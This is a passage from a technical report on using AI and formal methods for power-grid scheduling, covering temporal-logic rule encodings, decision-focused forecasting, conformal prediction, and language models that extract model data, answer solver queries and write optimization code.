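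*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) presents a method that lists the ways to satisfy a rule and tries the most promising first. In the reserve rule, for example, hours 1 to 4 and hours 2 to 5 are overlapping windows. There are 16 ways to pick a good hour for each, but only four matter: a good hour 2, 3 or 4, which covers both windows, or good hours 1 and 5 together. Once the method fixes one of these options, it solves an ordinary nonlinear program without binary variables.

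In tests with vehicles that had to recharge and then reach a goal, SCIP found a valid plan in all ten runs with three vehicles but in only one of ten with eight. The new method solved the eight-vehicle case in 134.5 seconds. However, it gives no bound on the objective value, so a planner who used it for its speed would have no optimality gap. It can also miss a valid plan if the nonlinear solver fails on the right option.

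The greatest speed-up comes from a method for a narrower kind of rule. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) tests whether a system can reach a region within a time window and then stay there. It does not divide time into steps, so its running time stayed below 0.3 milliseconds for horizons of up to 1,000 seconds. By comparison, only 18 of the 60 mixed-integer runs finished. With steps of a tenth of a second, the mixed-integer method took 3.4 seconds for a 10-second horizon and 40 seconds for a 50-second one.

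*Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) instead shortens the horizon by planning one task at a time. In an example with three tasks and about 50 steps, the horizon never exceeds 11 steps. This approach may miss a plan that is better for the whole sequence.

All of these gains come from better encodings and algorithms, without machine learning. The tests involve robots and vehicles, so they do not show how nested rules would affect a grid model with hundreds of thousands of constraints.

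### Translating rules from plain language

AI could also help write the rules. Dalrymple lists converting between human and formal languages among the tasks for AI. Few grid operators know temporal logic, so a reliable translator would let them use the encodings above without a specialist.

Translation is difficult because ordinary sentences leave things out. The reserve rule allows a plan that alternates three hours of 30 MW reserve with one hour of 40 MW all day. Reserve would be low three-quarters of the time, even though it always "recovers within three steps". The operator probably meant that reserve should recover and then stay up for a while. The formula for that has another "always" inside the "eventually", and the translator would have to ask how long reserve must stay up.

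A translator can also make a mistake such as omitting the outer "always", so that the formula checks the rule only at the first hour. Of the 256 possible patterns of low and sufficient reserve over eight hours, the correct rule accepts 208 and the faulty one accepts 240. The two formulas agree on seven patterns out of eight, so a few random tests could easily miss the error. A pattern with one hour of sufficient reserve followed by four or more low hours would expose it.

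Even a low error rate matters when a specification has many rules. If a translator gets each rule right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting all 50 rules right in a 50-rule specification. AI translation of whole optimization problems was less than 98% accurate in the test described in the background section, where 7.5% of the "optimal" results from optimization models written by Claude Opus 4.6 had the wrong objective value.

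In a revision of the thesis, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and calls for tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples. For the reserve rule, such a tool might display the plan whose reserve is low for three hours out of four. An operator could then judge whether that plan is acceptable without reading the formula.

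### Endless horizons and probabilities

A mixed-integer program has a finite number of variables, but "always" in LTL covers infinitely many time steps. Wolff and colleagues handle this by making the plan end in a state it has already visited, so that the steps between the two visits can repeat forever. One extra binary variable per step indicates whether the loop begins there.

The loop can allow circular reasoning. "Eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds now or if "eventually *p*" is true at the next step. If the loop has only one state, the next step is the same as the current one, so the solver could set "eventually *p*" to true even if *p* never holds. Wolff and colleagues add auxiliary variables to prevent this.

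If the method finds no plan of a given length, a longer one may still exist. A system with continuous quantities may also have valid plans that never repeat. For a grid, a weekly loop would work only if demand repeated exactly from week to week.

Raman and colleagues offer a more practical method for rules of the form "always *φ*", where *φ* covers a limited period. The controller plans ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again, while keeping enough history to check *φ*. The theorem guarantees that the rule holds indefinitely if every new planning problem has a solution and the forecasts are exact, but not that a solution will always exist.

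Requiring a rule to hold with a given probability makes the program larger. Suppose the reserve rule must hold on 99% of days, and the planner has 1,000 possible demand patterns for tomorrow. Each pattern needs its own 24 binaries, plus one to record whether the rule held, for a total of 25,000. Another constraint requires at least 990 of the 1,000 recording binaries to equal 1. The result holds for the sample, but bounding the risk on a new day still requires the theorems from the previous section.

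Putting the probability inside the rule is harder, as in "in every hour, whatever has happened so far, the chance of recovering within three hours is at least 99%". The operator can respond differently to different histories, so the rule applies to a policy instead of a single plan. Even with only three possible demand levels per hour, a day has about 2.8 × 10¹¹ histories, far too many to list in one mixed-integer program. Methods that do not track every history separately may still work.

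### Harm compared with doing nothing

One example specification in Dalrymple's original thesis goes beyond these rules. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. This requires comparing two sequences of events under the same unknown conditions, one with the controller's action and one without, whereas an STL formula is evaluated on one sequence at a time. Dalrymple accepts that such counterfactual questions probably require an extended specification language.

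Existing methods are enough in a simple case. Suppose A and B are already running, and a controller proposes to replace B with C for the next day, which would reduce capacity from 200 MW to 160 MW. With the Gaussian demand from the previous section, the new plan has a 30.9% chance of a shortage, compared with 0.6% for keeping A and B. The replacement would cause a shortage if demand is between 160 and 200 MW, which has a probability of 30.2%.

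Before the optimization starts, the planner can calculate the outcome of doing nothing. A 5% limit on this kind of harm then becomes an ordinary chance constraint, which requires a probability of at least 95% that capacity covers demand or demand exceeds 200 MW.

The result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. All three generators in the original example are initially off, so doing nothing would black out the town. Any shortage under a plan would then have happened anyway, so no plan could count as harmful. Someone has to choose a reasonable baseline, such as the previous day's schedule or the plan a human operator would have used.

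Total shortage is also too coarse to measure harm to individuals. At a demand of 210 MW, both the old plan and a new one that keeps A and B running would leave the grid 10 MW short. If the new plan disconnected a different district, its residents would lose power because of the controller, even though the total shortage was the same. A specification that protects individuals would need variables for who loses power in each case.

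The comparison becomes much harder when other people respond to the controller. If traders change their bids after seeing its schedule, the planner cannot reuse those bids for the case in which the controller does nothing. The world model would have to predict what the traders would have bid, and no historical record contains both versions of the same day. A solver could compare the two cases once it had both from the model, but its proof would depend on causal assumptions that are much harder to test than a generator's capacity.

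## Forecasts that feed an optimizer

An operator needs a forecast of tomorrow's demand to apply any of these rules to tomorrow's schedule. Usually, a forecasting model predicts the unknown quantities, and an optimizer then uses the predictions as if they were certain, an approach researchers call predict-then-optimize. Forecasting is one of the oldest uses of machine learning in planning, so it is a natural place to look for what AI adds.

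### Equal errors with unequal costs

Suppose the operator of the three generators decides a day ahead which ones to run, adjusts their outputs once the true demand is known, and loses £6,000 for every megawatt-hour of unmet demand. True demand turns out to be 110 MW, so the best choice would have been to run A and C, at a cost of £3,800. The table shows what happens with two forecasts that are each wrong by 15 MW.

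| Forecast (MW) | Units switched on | Cost the solver reports | Actual cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | A | £2,900 | £63,000 | £59,200 |
| 125 | A and B | £4,750 | £4,000 | £200 |

Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision under the true data. The low forecast leaves the town 10 MW short even with A at full capacity, while the high one only leads the operator to switch on B when C would have been slightly cheaper. Yet both forecasts have the same squared error, the most common measure of accuracy.

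Both plans are optimal for the demand the solver received, so a certificate would reveal neither the clerk's typing error nor the wrong forecast. A clerk can correct a typing error, but even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong by 15 MW.

The most accurate forecast can be the wrong number to give the optimizer. Suppose demand follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 95 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW. A forecast of 95 MW minimizes expected squared error, but with that input the solver leaves C off. Demand then exceeds A's capacity 31% of the time, and the average loss from shortages is about £11,900. Switching on C would remove almost all of that loss for about £240. C is worth switching on whenever mean demand is above about 74 MW, so on those days an operator whose optimizer accepts only one number should enter a figure above 100 MW.

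This is a form of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many customers will come. Liu (2026) gives the solution in *Decision-Focused Learning*. If each unit of stock costs *c* and each lost sale costs *p*, the seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability (*p* − *c*)/*p*. If spare capacity cost £60 per megawatt and a shortage £6,000, the right amount of capacity would be the 99th percentile of demand. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) applies the same reasoning to wind and solar power, where a shortage costs far more than a surplus.

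Grid operators already make this correction by hand. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) cites California's adjusted demand forecasts as an example.

### Regret as a training target

Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model to reduce the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts. The obvious way to do this is to use regret as the training loss, but most models learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the forecast moved slightly. With a true demand of 110 MW, the regret is:

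| Forecast (MW) | Units switched on | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 100 | A | £59,200 |
| 100 to 120 | A and C | £0 |
| 120 to 200 | A and B | £200 |
| 200 to 260 | All three | £300 |

Raising the forecast from 95 to 96 does not change the regret, so the gradient is zero and does not show which way to adjust the model. At 100 the regret drops abruptly by £59,200, so the gradient does not exist there. Liu describes the same pattern for linear programs with uncertain costs, where regret is constant across all predictions that lead to the same decision and jumps where the decision changes.

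Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced regret with an upper bound that has a useful slope. Their method, SPO+, applies when the unknown quantities are costs in a linear objective. Let *c* be the true costs and *ĉ* the predicted ones, and write *c*·*w* for the cost of plan *w* under *c*. Let *w*(*c*) be the cheapest plan under *c*, and *z*(*c*) its cost. Then:

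> regret = *c*·*w*(*ĉ*) − *z*(*c*)
>
> = (*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w*(*ĉ*) + 2*z*(*ĉ*) − *z*(*c*), because *ĉ*·*w*(*ĉ*) equals *z*(*ĉ*)
>
> ≤ max (*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w* + 2*z*(*ĉ*) − *z*(*c*), taking the maximum over every feasible plan *w*, because *w*(*ĉ*) is one of them
>
> ≤ max (*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w* + 2*ĉ*·*w*(*c*) − *z*(*c*), because *w*(*c*) is feasible and so costs at least *z*(*ĉ*) under the predicted costs

The last line is the SPO+ loss. It is convex in *ĉ*, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The factor of 2 is a convenient choice, but any positive number would give a valid bound.

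For example, suppose the operator knows that demand will be 110 MW, runs A at full capacity, and must choose B or C for the last 10 MW. B would cost £1,000. C will cost £800, but the operator has only a forecast, £*k*. Regret is zero if *k* is below 1,000 and £200 if it is above. The SPO+ loss is 2(*k* − 900) if *k* is above 900 and zero otherwise. With a forecast of £1,100, the loss is £400 and its slope is 2, so training lowers the forecast until it reaches £900, which is £100 below the point where the decision changes. To find the slope, the training program solves the problem once more with costs 2*ĉ* − *c* and compares the resulting plan with the best plan under the true costs *c*.

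Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret when the cost distribution is fully known, continuous, and symmetric about its mean. Their method does not carry over directly to uncertain demand, because demand appears in the constraints, and a plan that is feasible for the forecast may be infeasible for the actual demand. Liu adds that when several demands are uncertain, there may be no single forecast that leads the optimizer to the best decision.

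### Differentiating through the optimizer

Uncertain constraints require a different method, which treats the optimizer as one more layer of the neural network. The network's parameters determine the forecast, the forecast determines the schedule, and the schedule determines the cost under the true data. Training requires the derivative of each step with respect to the one before. At an optimum, the schedule and its dual prices satisfy a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Differentiating the equations shows how the schedule changes when the forecast changes slightly.

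Suppose A and B are both running and their costs are quadratic, 0.1*a*² and 0.3*b*². The cheapest schedule makes their marginal costs equal, so 0.2*a* = 0.6*b*, and A supplies three-quarters of demand. For each extra megawatt in the forecast, A's output rises by 0.75 MW and B's by 0.25 MW, which are the derivatives that training needs.

With linear costs, one unit would supply the whole extra megawatt until it reached its limit, and the derivative would then jump. According to Xu and Teng, the KKT equations of a linear program may not determine a unique gradient, which makes training unstable. On/off decisions are even harder to handle because a small change in the forecast usually doesn't change them. The method is therefore better suited to dispatch than to unit commitment.

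It is also slow, because training requires solving an optimization problem many times for every example. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) calls running time and scalability central obstacles to applying such methods to realistic problems. On a 24-hour dispatch problem for a 118-bus test network, Xu and Teng reduced the time for one pass through a year of data from about 39 minutes to about 10. That makes experiments practical at this size, but MISO's network has nearly 400 times as many buses.

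### When decision-focused training beats accuracy

Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, tested decision-focused training on data from an experimental microgrid in Milan, a small local network with solar panels, a battery and electric-car chargers. The battery schedule is fixed a day ahead. When real demand and sunshine differ from the forecast, the microgrid has to trade with the main grid or cut off some of its load (load shedding). Decision-focused training reduced operating costs by 3.78% under normal conditions and by 30.60% when the connection to the main grid was constrained. It also almost eliminated load shedding, even though the forecasts had larger statistical errors.

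Training had presumably biased the forecasts toward the less costly kind of error, as with the 125 MW forecast above. A simpler remedy might have achieved some of the same saving, because the comparison system planned around a single forecast with no safety margin. A fairer comparison would use an accurate forecast combined with a chance constraint.

The results were less favourable in Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*. They scheduled a battery that buys and sells electricity in the Indian day-ahead market and compared five decision-focused methods with ordinary statistical forecasts. The figures are regret in rupees per megawatt of battery per year:

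| Forecast | 1,158 days to August 2026 | 53 days, September–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three statistical forecasts | 243,000 | 290,000 |
| Linear regression | 317,000 | 267,000 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 290,000 | 332,000 |
| Previous day's prices | 414,000 | 353,000 |

The neural network was the best of the five decision-focused methods over the long period. It beat the regression but did clearly worse than the simple average, and giving all five methods 13 times as much training did not change that result. The later days were unusual, with 62% of prices at the regulator's cap, up from 17% before. None of the decision-focused methods beat the regression or the average in that period, although most of the differences from the average were not statistically significant. Over the long period, the average's advantage over the neural network was worth only about 0.7%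 of the profit available with perfect foresight.

Mukherjee and Panda also identify a problem between the two steps of the pipeline, where making a forecast more accurate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose prices will be 5 and then 10, the forecast is 7 and then 14, and a round trip of buying and selling costs 4. The forecast gap of 7 justifies the trade, which earns 1 at the actual prices. If the operator first lowers the forecast to a legal cap of 10, the mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the gap shrinks to 3 and the battery stays idle. Decision-focused training is especially prone to this problem. For a battery without energy losses, adding the same amount to every price changes no decision, so training on decisions does little to keep the general price level accurate. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) states more generally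 that the gradient of regret is the gradient of squared error with the decision-irrelevant part filtered out. A later step, such as the price cap, can make an irrelevant error relevant and therefore costly.

The two studies may disagree because the unknown quantities appear in different parts of the optimization problem. In the Indian market, the unknown is a price in a linear objective. Liu shows that the optimizer then needs only the expected price, which is what training for accuracy aims to predict. In Milan, the unknowns are demand and solar output, which appear in the constraints, and there the expected value is often the wrong target.

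The best way to train a forecasting model also depends on how well the model can fit the data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues proved in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) that decision-focused training has a statistical advantage when the model cannot represent the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. When the model is nearly right, conventional fitting can be better. An earlier theorem in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that the ranking reverses completely between the two cases. Liu attributes this to regret discarding much of the information in the data. This helps fit a crude model to what matters for the decision, but it loses evidence that a good model could use. Where only prices are uncertain, the case for decision-focused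 training should therefore weaken as forecasting models become more flexible.

### Conformal prediction

Decision-focused training does not limit the probability of a shortage. Conformal prediction does, by turning any forecast into a set of possible outcomes with a stated coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true value. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs some past days that the forecaster did not train on. With 99 such days and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

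1. For each day, record how far demand exceeded the forecast, counting overestimates as negative.
2. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, which is also the fifth largest.
3. Add that error to tomorrow's forecast to get an upper limit on demand.

Tomorrow's error will bring the total to 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the chosen error. This holds however the forecaster works. A poor forecaster gets a wider margin than a good one, with the same coverage.

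The optimizer then plans for the worst case in the set, an approach called robust optimization. With a margin of 20 MW, a forecast of 95 MW means the plan must meet any demand up to 115 MW. Switching on A and C is the cheapest way to do that, so the forecast that led to a regret of £59,200 now leads to none. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves in general that a decision chosen for the worst case in a covering set does at least as well as it would in that worst case, with a probability no lower than the coverage. This guarantee resembles a chance constraint. Unlike an ambiguity set, which contains distributions, the set here contains levels of demand.

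A set that is too large can make the plan needlessly expensive, particularly when many quantities are uncertain. If the operator supplied ten towns, a set that allowed all ten to reach their highest demand at once would require far more capacity than the town-by-town records justify. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore learns a shape for the set that is suited to the decision, then calibrates the set on held-out data to preserve the coverage. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) instead selects which directions of uncertainty to guard against before calibrating the set's size.

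The guarantee can fail because it assumes that tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds if the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but a trend or a change of season violates it. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a 95th percentile of 20 MW, and the new data centre from the earlier example adds 25 MW that the forecaster does not expect. Coverage would fall from 95% to about 34%. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows how to build sets that keep their coverage under each of several listed distributions, so an operator could ask for 95% in both summer and winter. These sets are larger, and the guarantee does not extend to changes missing from the list, such as an unexpected data centre.

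Coverage is also an average over days. A set that always contained demand on ordinary days, but only half the time on the 10% of days with extreme weather, would still have 95% coverage. A grid operator most needs the margin on those extreme days.

### Forecasts in use at utilities

Utilities have begun to quantify the benefit of AI forecasts. In *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, Larson (2026) reports savings at two US utilities of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. These are the companies' own figures, and the hourly one is a maximum, so it cannot be converted into an annual saving. In *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, DiGangi (2026) writes that Santee Cooper, which is state-owned, also plans to use AI for weather, demand and financial planning.

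Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that other utilities are held back because the quality of AI outputs is uneven and staff often cannot audit them. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. For an operator who has to explain a shortage to a regulator, that inability could outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

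General-purpose AI models can also decide which forecasts are worth buying. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) gave language models a budget to buy forecasts in 1,251 electricity and cycle-hire cases, then had them choose how much capacity to contract for. GPT-6 Astra bought cheap short-range forecasts selectively, spent 2.5% of its budget, and made better decisions than fixed purchasing rules. The contracts were simulated, but a forecasting model alone does not perform this task.

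These gains come from ordinary machine learning. None of the forecasting systems above came with a proof about its effects, and the best performer in the long Indian test was an average of three statistical methods. Conformal prediction does provide a guarantee, but statisticians had developed it by 2005, and it works equally well with a forecast made by hand. In guaranteed-safe AI, a forecast is part of the world model, and improving it lowers the cost of a given level of safety. For instance, with a forecast of 85 MW and a margin of 20 MW, the operator has to pay £100 to switch on C. A better forecaster with a margin of 10 MW would let the operator run A alone, with the same 95% coverage.

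## Turning documents and operators' knowledge into model data

An optimizer needs more than a demand forecast. The table for the three generators also lists capacities, switching costs and running costs. At a real power station, Unit A's running cost of £20 per megawatt-hour might come from a fuel contract, its 100 MW capacity from the manufacturer's drawings, and its £1,000 switching cost from an engineer's estimate of wear. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the model's sets, such as the set of units available tomorrow, which may take a phone call to find out. All of this happens before the solver runs, so the solver's certificate does not cover it.

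### A missed maintenance note

Suppose an engineer writes that a worn bearing limits A to 60 MW until Friday, but the note never reaches the person or program that prepares the data. The solver receives a capacity of 100 MW. It schedules A at 100 MW and B at 50 MW for £6,000, proves that the plan is optimal, and can supply a valid certificate. When the plan is run, A can produce only 60 MW, which leaves the plan 40 MW short. With the correct limit, the solver would have scheduled A at 60 MW and B at 90 MW for £7,200.

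The damage depends on which other units are running. At a demand of 150 MW, B is already on and has 50 MW to spare, so the operator could raise its output and end up with the £7,200 plan anyway. At a demand of 100 MW, the solver would have switched on A alone, and the shortage would last until another unit could start.

The wrong figure here, 100 MW, looks more plausible than the clerk's 1,000 MW in the background section because it is A's capacity in any normal week. A program can also find a note and misread it. If a note limited C to 60% of its usual 60 MW and the program recorded the limit as 60 MW, C's capacity would stay at 60 MW instead of falling to 36 MW.

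### Extraction in use

California ISO began testing language models on outage reports in 2025. Its engineers read these reports for mentions of items such as transformers and downed lines, then calculate how each could affect the grid, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The pilot uses Genie, a platform from the software company OATI, in which one AI agent searches for those keywords. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described it as the first such use of AI by a US grid operator. OATI divided the work among agents to validate each task separately. These checks should reveal when an agent misreads a report, but they would miss any report that never reaches an agent. Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that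 the tool could be integrated in December 2025 if it shortened reviews without reducing reliability.

Microsoft has used language models to track changes in its demand plan for data-centre hardware. The system, described in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025), compares successive versions of the plan. It emails planners a list of the changes, with the person and the input behind each one, and points out possible errors. Planners used to spend about a week on this comparison, which now takes minutes.

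The same chapter reports that a carmaker used language models to search thousands of supplier contracts and found volume discounts worth millions of dollars that its buyers had not been claiming. Overlooking a discount makes a cost coefficient in a purchasing model wrong, and a solver could then prove the wrong choice of supplier optimal.

Other systems help a planner assemble the data from scratch. *ORPilot* interviews the user, one question at a time, then specifies the tables it needs and checks that the uploaded files are complete and consistent. Companies often lack the exact figures a model requires. A delivery firm may have coordinates but no distances, or a ledger of individual orders but no weekly totals. Another agent then writes and runs a short program to calculate the missing figures. The data stay in files outside the prompt, partly to reduce the risk that the language model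 will invent numbers.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

The benchmark *NLData2Opt* tests whether language models can do these calculations and use the results correctly. It adapts 1,126 existing linear problems, some with whole-number variables. In the simplest setting, the problem description contains every number. The other settings move the numbers into separate tables, and some also remove a needed figure. In a derivation task, the language model must calculate the missing figure. For unit A, the tables might give a gross output of 110 MW and the station's own consumption of 10 MW, instead of the capacity of 100 MW. In a prediction task, the language model must estimate a future value from past ones. Versions with irrelevant columns bring the total to nine settings.

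The researchers tested ten language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, and three specialized methods. Each had one attempt to write a model file and a data file, which a solver then ran. The table shows averages over all the methods, without irrelevant columns:

| Setting | Program ran | Objective value exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the description | 51% | 23% |
| Numbers in separate tables | 45% | 22% |
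| Figures to derive | 42% | 8% |
| One value to predict | 37% | 7% |
| Several values to predict | 41% | 8% |

When figures had to be derived, about four in five of the programs that ran gave the wrong objective value. In one common mistake, the language models wrote several false constraints instead of adding up the components of a total.

These averages understate what good systems can do. Some of the models were small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero even when the description included all the numbers, which suggests a problem with the required format more than with the mathematics. Many programs failed because the names in the two files did not match, which an agent could fix by reading the error message and retrying. But a wrong number produces no error message, so retrying will probably increase the share of programs that run more than the share of running programs that are correct.

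Even the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse when it had to derive the numbers: its average score on the largest group of problems fell to 0.34, from 0.75 when the description gave them. The score gives partial credit for an objective value close to the correct one, so it is not a success rate. An answer that missed the maintenance note would score 0.83, because £6,000 is 17% below the correct £7,200.

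Requiring exact matches is a harsh test of prediction, because past values rarely determine a future one exactly. The researchers therefore repeated the prediction tasks with the true future values supplied. Llama 3.3 70B's score with one value to predict rose only from 0.182 to 0.185. Claude Opus 4.6 improved in two of the four prediction settings and did worse in the other two. Better forecasts alone would not have solved the problem, because the language models often failed to put the right value in the right place.

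### Knowledge that no document contains

The benchmark supplies its tables, but companies may struggle to produce such tables. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, from ARIA, the British government agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, presents evidence from the pharmaceutical industry. The software start-up HASH carried out the research for its SAILS project, conducting over 100 interviews in 2025 with more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 companies.

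Access to usable data was "the most consistent barrier" to pilot projects. Some factory machines store their data only locally, and suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share theirs. Staff connect the official systems with spreadsheets and macros, which often contain important planning logic. Other knowledge exists only in people's heads, such as how they weighed a past trade-off or when they could bend a rule. A language model cannot extract this from a document, so HASH has been working with experts to write it down.

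Interviewees also said they corrected planning parameters by hand when the parameters did not match real operations. In the three-generator example, the table lists a limit of 100 MW for A, but every operator might know that A never exceeds 90 MW in hot weather. A program that copied the table perfectly would still give the solver the wrong limit on hot days.

HASH has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a platform for integrating company data. Its report also does not give the number of interviewees who raised each problem. The claim about manual adjustments is more credible because grid operators make them too, as the blocked dispatch results in California showed.

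### Asking the solver questions

Planners can contribute some of their own knowledge if they can question a plan. Someone who had heard about the bearing might ask, "What if A can only produce 60 MW?" *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) introduces OptiGuide, a system built to answer such questions. A language model translates the question into a change to the solver's input, the solver finds the new optimum, and the language model explains the result. Here it would report that the plan's cost rises by £1,200 to £7,200. With GPT-4, OptiGuide was 93% accurate on average across five test scenarios.

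Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the system in use at Microsoft is around 90% accurate and saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating hardware allocations. At that accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions should expect about one wrong answer. When an answer is wrong, the solver may have correctly solved a different problem from the one the planner had in mind.

In *OptiChat* (2025), Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues extended the approach to more kinds of questions. Their first version, in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), dealt with models that have no feasible plan. OptiChat can also look up data, measure how sensitive the cost is to a parameter, and explain why a plan leaves out an alternative. It gives the language model ready-made functions for the standard tasks. Using OpenAI's o3, it answered 89% of 172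 test questions correctly. Without the functions, its accuracy at diagnosing infeasibility fell from 90% to 33%.

"Why not" questions were the hardest, with 78% accuracy, because the language model had to write a new constraint for each one. Across all question types, 65% of o3's errors were logic errors, such as code that ran but did not express what the user meant.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a solver for the reasoning. If a planner asks why the £6,000 plan uses B instead of C, their method adds two requirements to the model: B must be off, and the cost must not exceed £6,000. No plan satisfies both, so the software looks for a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. The conflict includes demand, A's capacity and the two new requirements, but not C's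 capacity. C is therefore large enough but too expensive, since it would have to supply 50 MW at £70 per megawatt-hour.

The language model then describes the conflict in words. On two kinds of scheduling problem, its explanations contained more relevant reasons and fewer errors than those it wrote without this help. A language model working alone may wrongly describe a more expensive alternative as infeasible. In this example, A and C are feasible but cost £600 more.

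Repairing an infeasible model is riskier than explaining why it is infeasible. At a demand of 270 MW, someone could make the three-generator model feasible by changing C's capacity from 60 MW to 70 MW in the file, but the power station would be no larger. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) inserted errors into supply-chain models and gave AI systems the solver's list of conflicting constraints. On average, 22 general-purpose systems restored feasibility in 27.6% of cases, compared with 97.2% for small systems trained on the task. About one in four feasible repairs still violated supply-chain theory. *OptiRepair* therefore adds a second phase, in which software tests each repaired plan with five rules, including one that limits how much orders may fluctuate relative to demand. Experts would have to write a version of these rules for each industry.

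### Checking the data

The simplest check is a range rule. A rule that caps A's capacity at 100 MW will reject the clerk's 1,000 MW, but it will accept 100 MW even when the bearing limits A to 60 MW.

A consistency rule compares two records. For example, software could require every unit with an open maintenance note to have either a reduced capacity or an engineer's statement that the work does not affect its output. This would catch the missed limit if the note was in a register the software could read, but not if the engineer had mentioned the limit only by phone.

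Provenance is a record of where each number came from. It would show that A's 100 MW came from the manufacturer's drawings, which might prompt a reviewer to look for something more recent. Microsoft's change reports contain this kind of information, and *ORPilot* can save a version of the model that links each parameter to its data file. But provenance covers only the documents that someone used, so it would not show the missing note.

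Reviewers who look only at the extracted values have the same problem, because they can find omissions only by reading the original documents. Suppose a program processes 500 notes and misses a limit in ten of them. A reviewer who reads 50 notes at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but will find only one on average. This helps estimate the error rate, but about nine limits would still be missing from the data behind tomorrow's schedule. Reading all 500 notes would cancel out the time saved. ARIA's report describes a similar problem, in which users who cannot trace an AI recommendation often repeat the analysis by hand, so the AI adds to their work.

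Measurements can reveal errors that the documents don't show. If the operator instructs unit A to produce 100 MW and its meter reads 60 MW, the operator will soon know that the model, the unit or the meter is wrong. But for a day-ahead schedule, the warning may come too late, because the operator has already decided which units to run. Meter readings can also expose a wrong limit only if the schedule reaches it. If low demand had kept A at 50 MW all week, its output would have matched the schedule every hour despite the wrong limit in the file.

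Errors that make the model too cautious can last even longer. Suppose engineers replace the bearing, but nobody removes the 60 MW limit. The solver will keep scheduling A at no more than 60 MW, and A will deliver what the schedule requires. At a demand of 150 MW, the outdated limit would cost £1,200 an hour without triggering an alarm. The original note included the words "until Friday", so a program that had extracted the date along with the limit could prompt an engineer on Friday to decide whether to renew it.

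## Optimization models written by AI

Besides data, a solver needs variables, constraints and an objective. Language models can now write these, and the code that passes them to the solver, from a plain-language description of the problem. The solver's certificate does not cover this step, just as it does not cover the data.

### From a description to solver code

Suppose the operator of the three generators types in the table of capacities and costs and asks for the cheapest way to supply 150 MW for an hour. Some systems have the language model sort such a request into five elements before writing any code. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this scheme from an earlier system called LLMOPT.

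| Element | Three-generator example |
|---|---|
| Sets | Units A, B and C |
| Parameters | Capacities, costs and demand |
| Variables | An output and an on/off switch for each unit |
| Objective | Minimize switching costs plus running costs |
| Constraints | Supply equals demand; each output is at most the unit's capacity times its switch |

The operator's request does not mention on/off variables, so the language model has to infer them from the cost of switching on each unit. It then turns the five elements into a short program that calls the solver.

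Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, distinguish two kinds of error. A syntactic error stops the program from running or leads the solver to report that no plan exists. A program with a semantic error runs normally, with no error message, but solves the wrong problem. In their test, a language model that reviewed its own work three times corrected 66.7% of its syntactic errors but only 21.4% of its semantic ones.

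### Pipelines, fine-tuning and solver feedback

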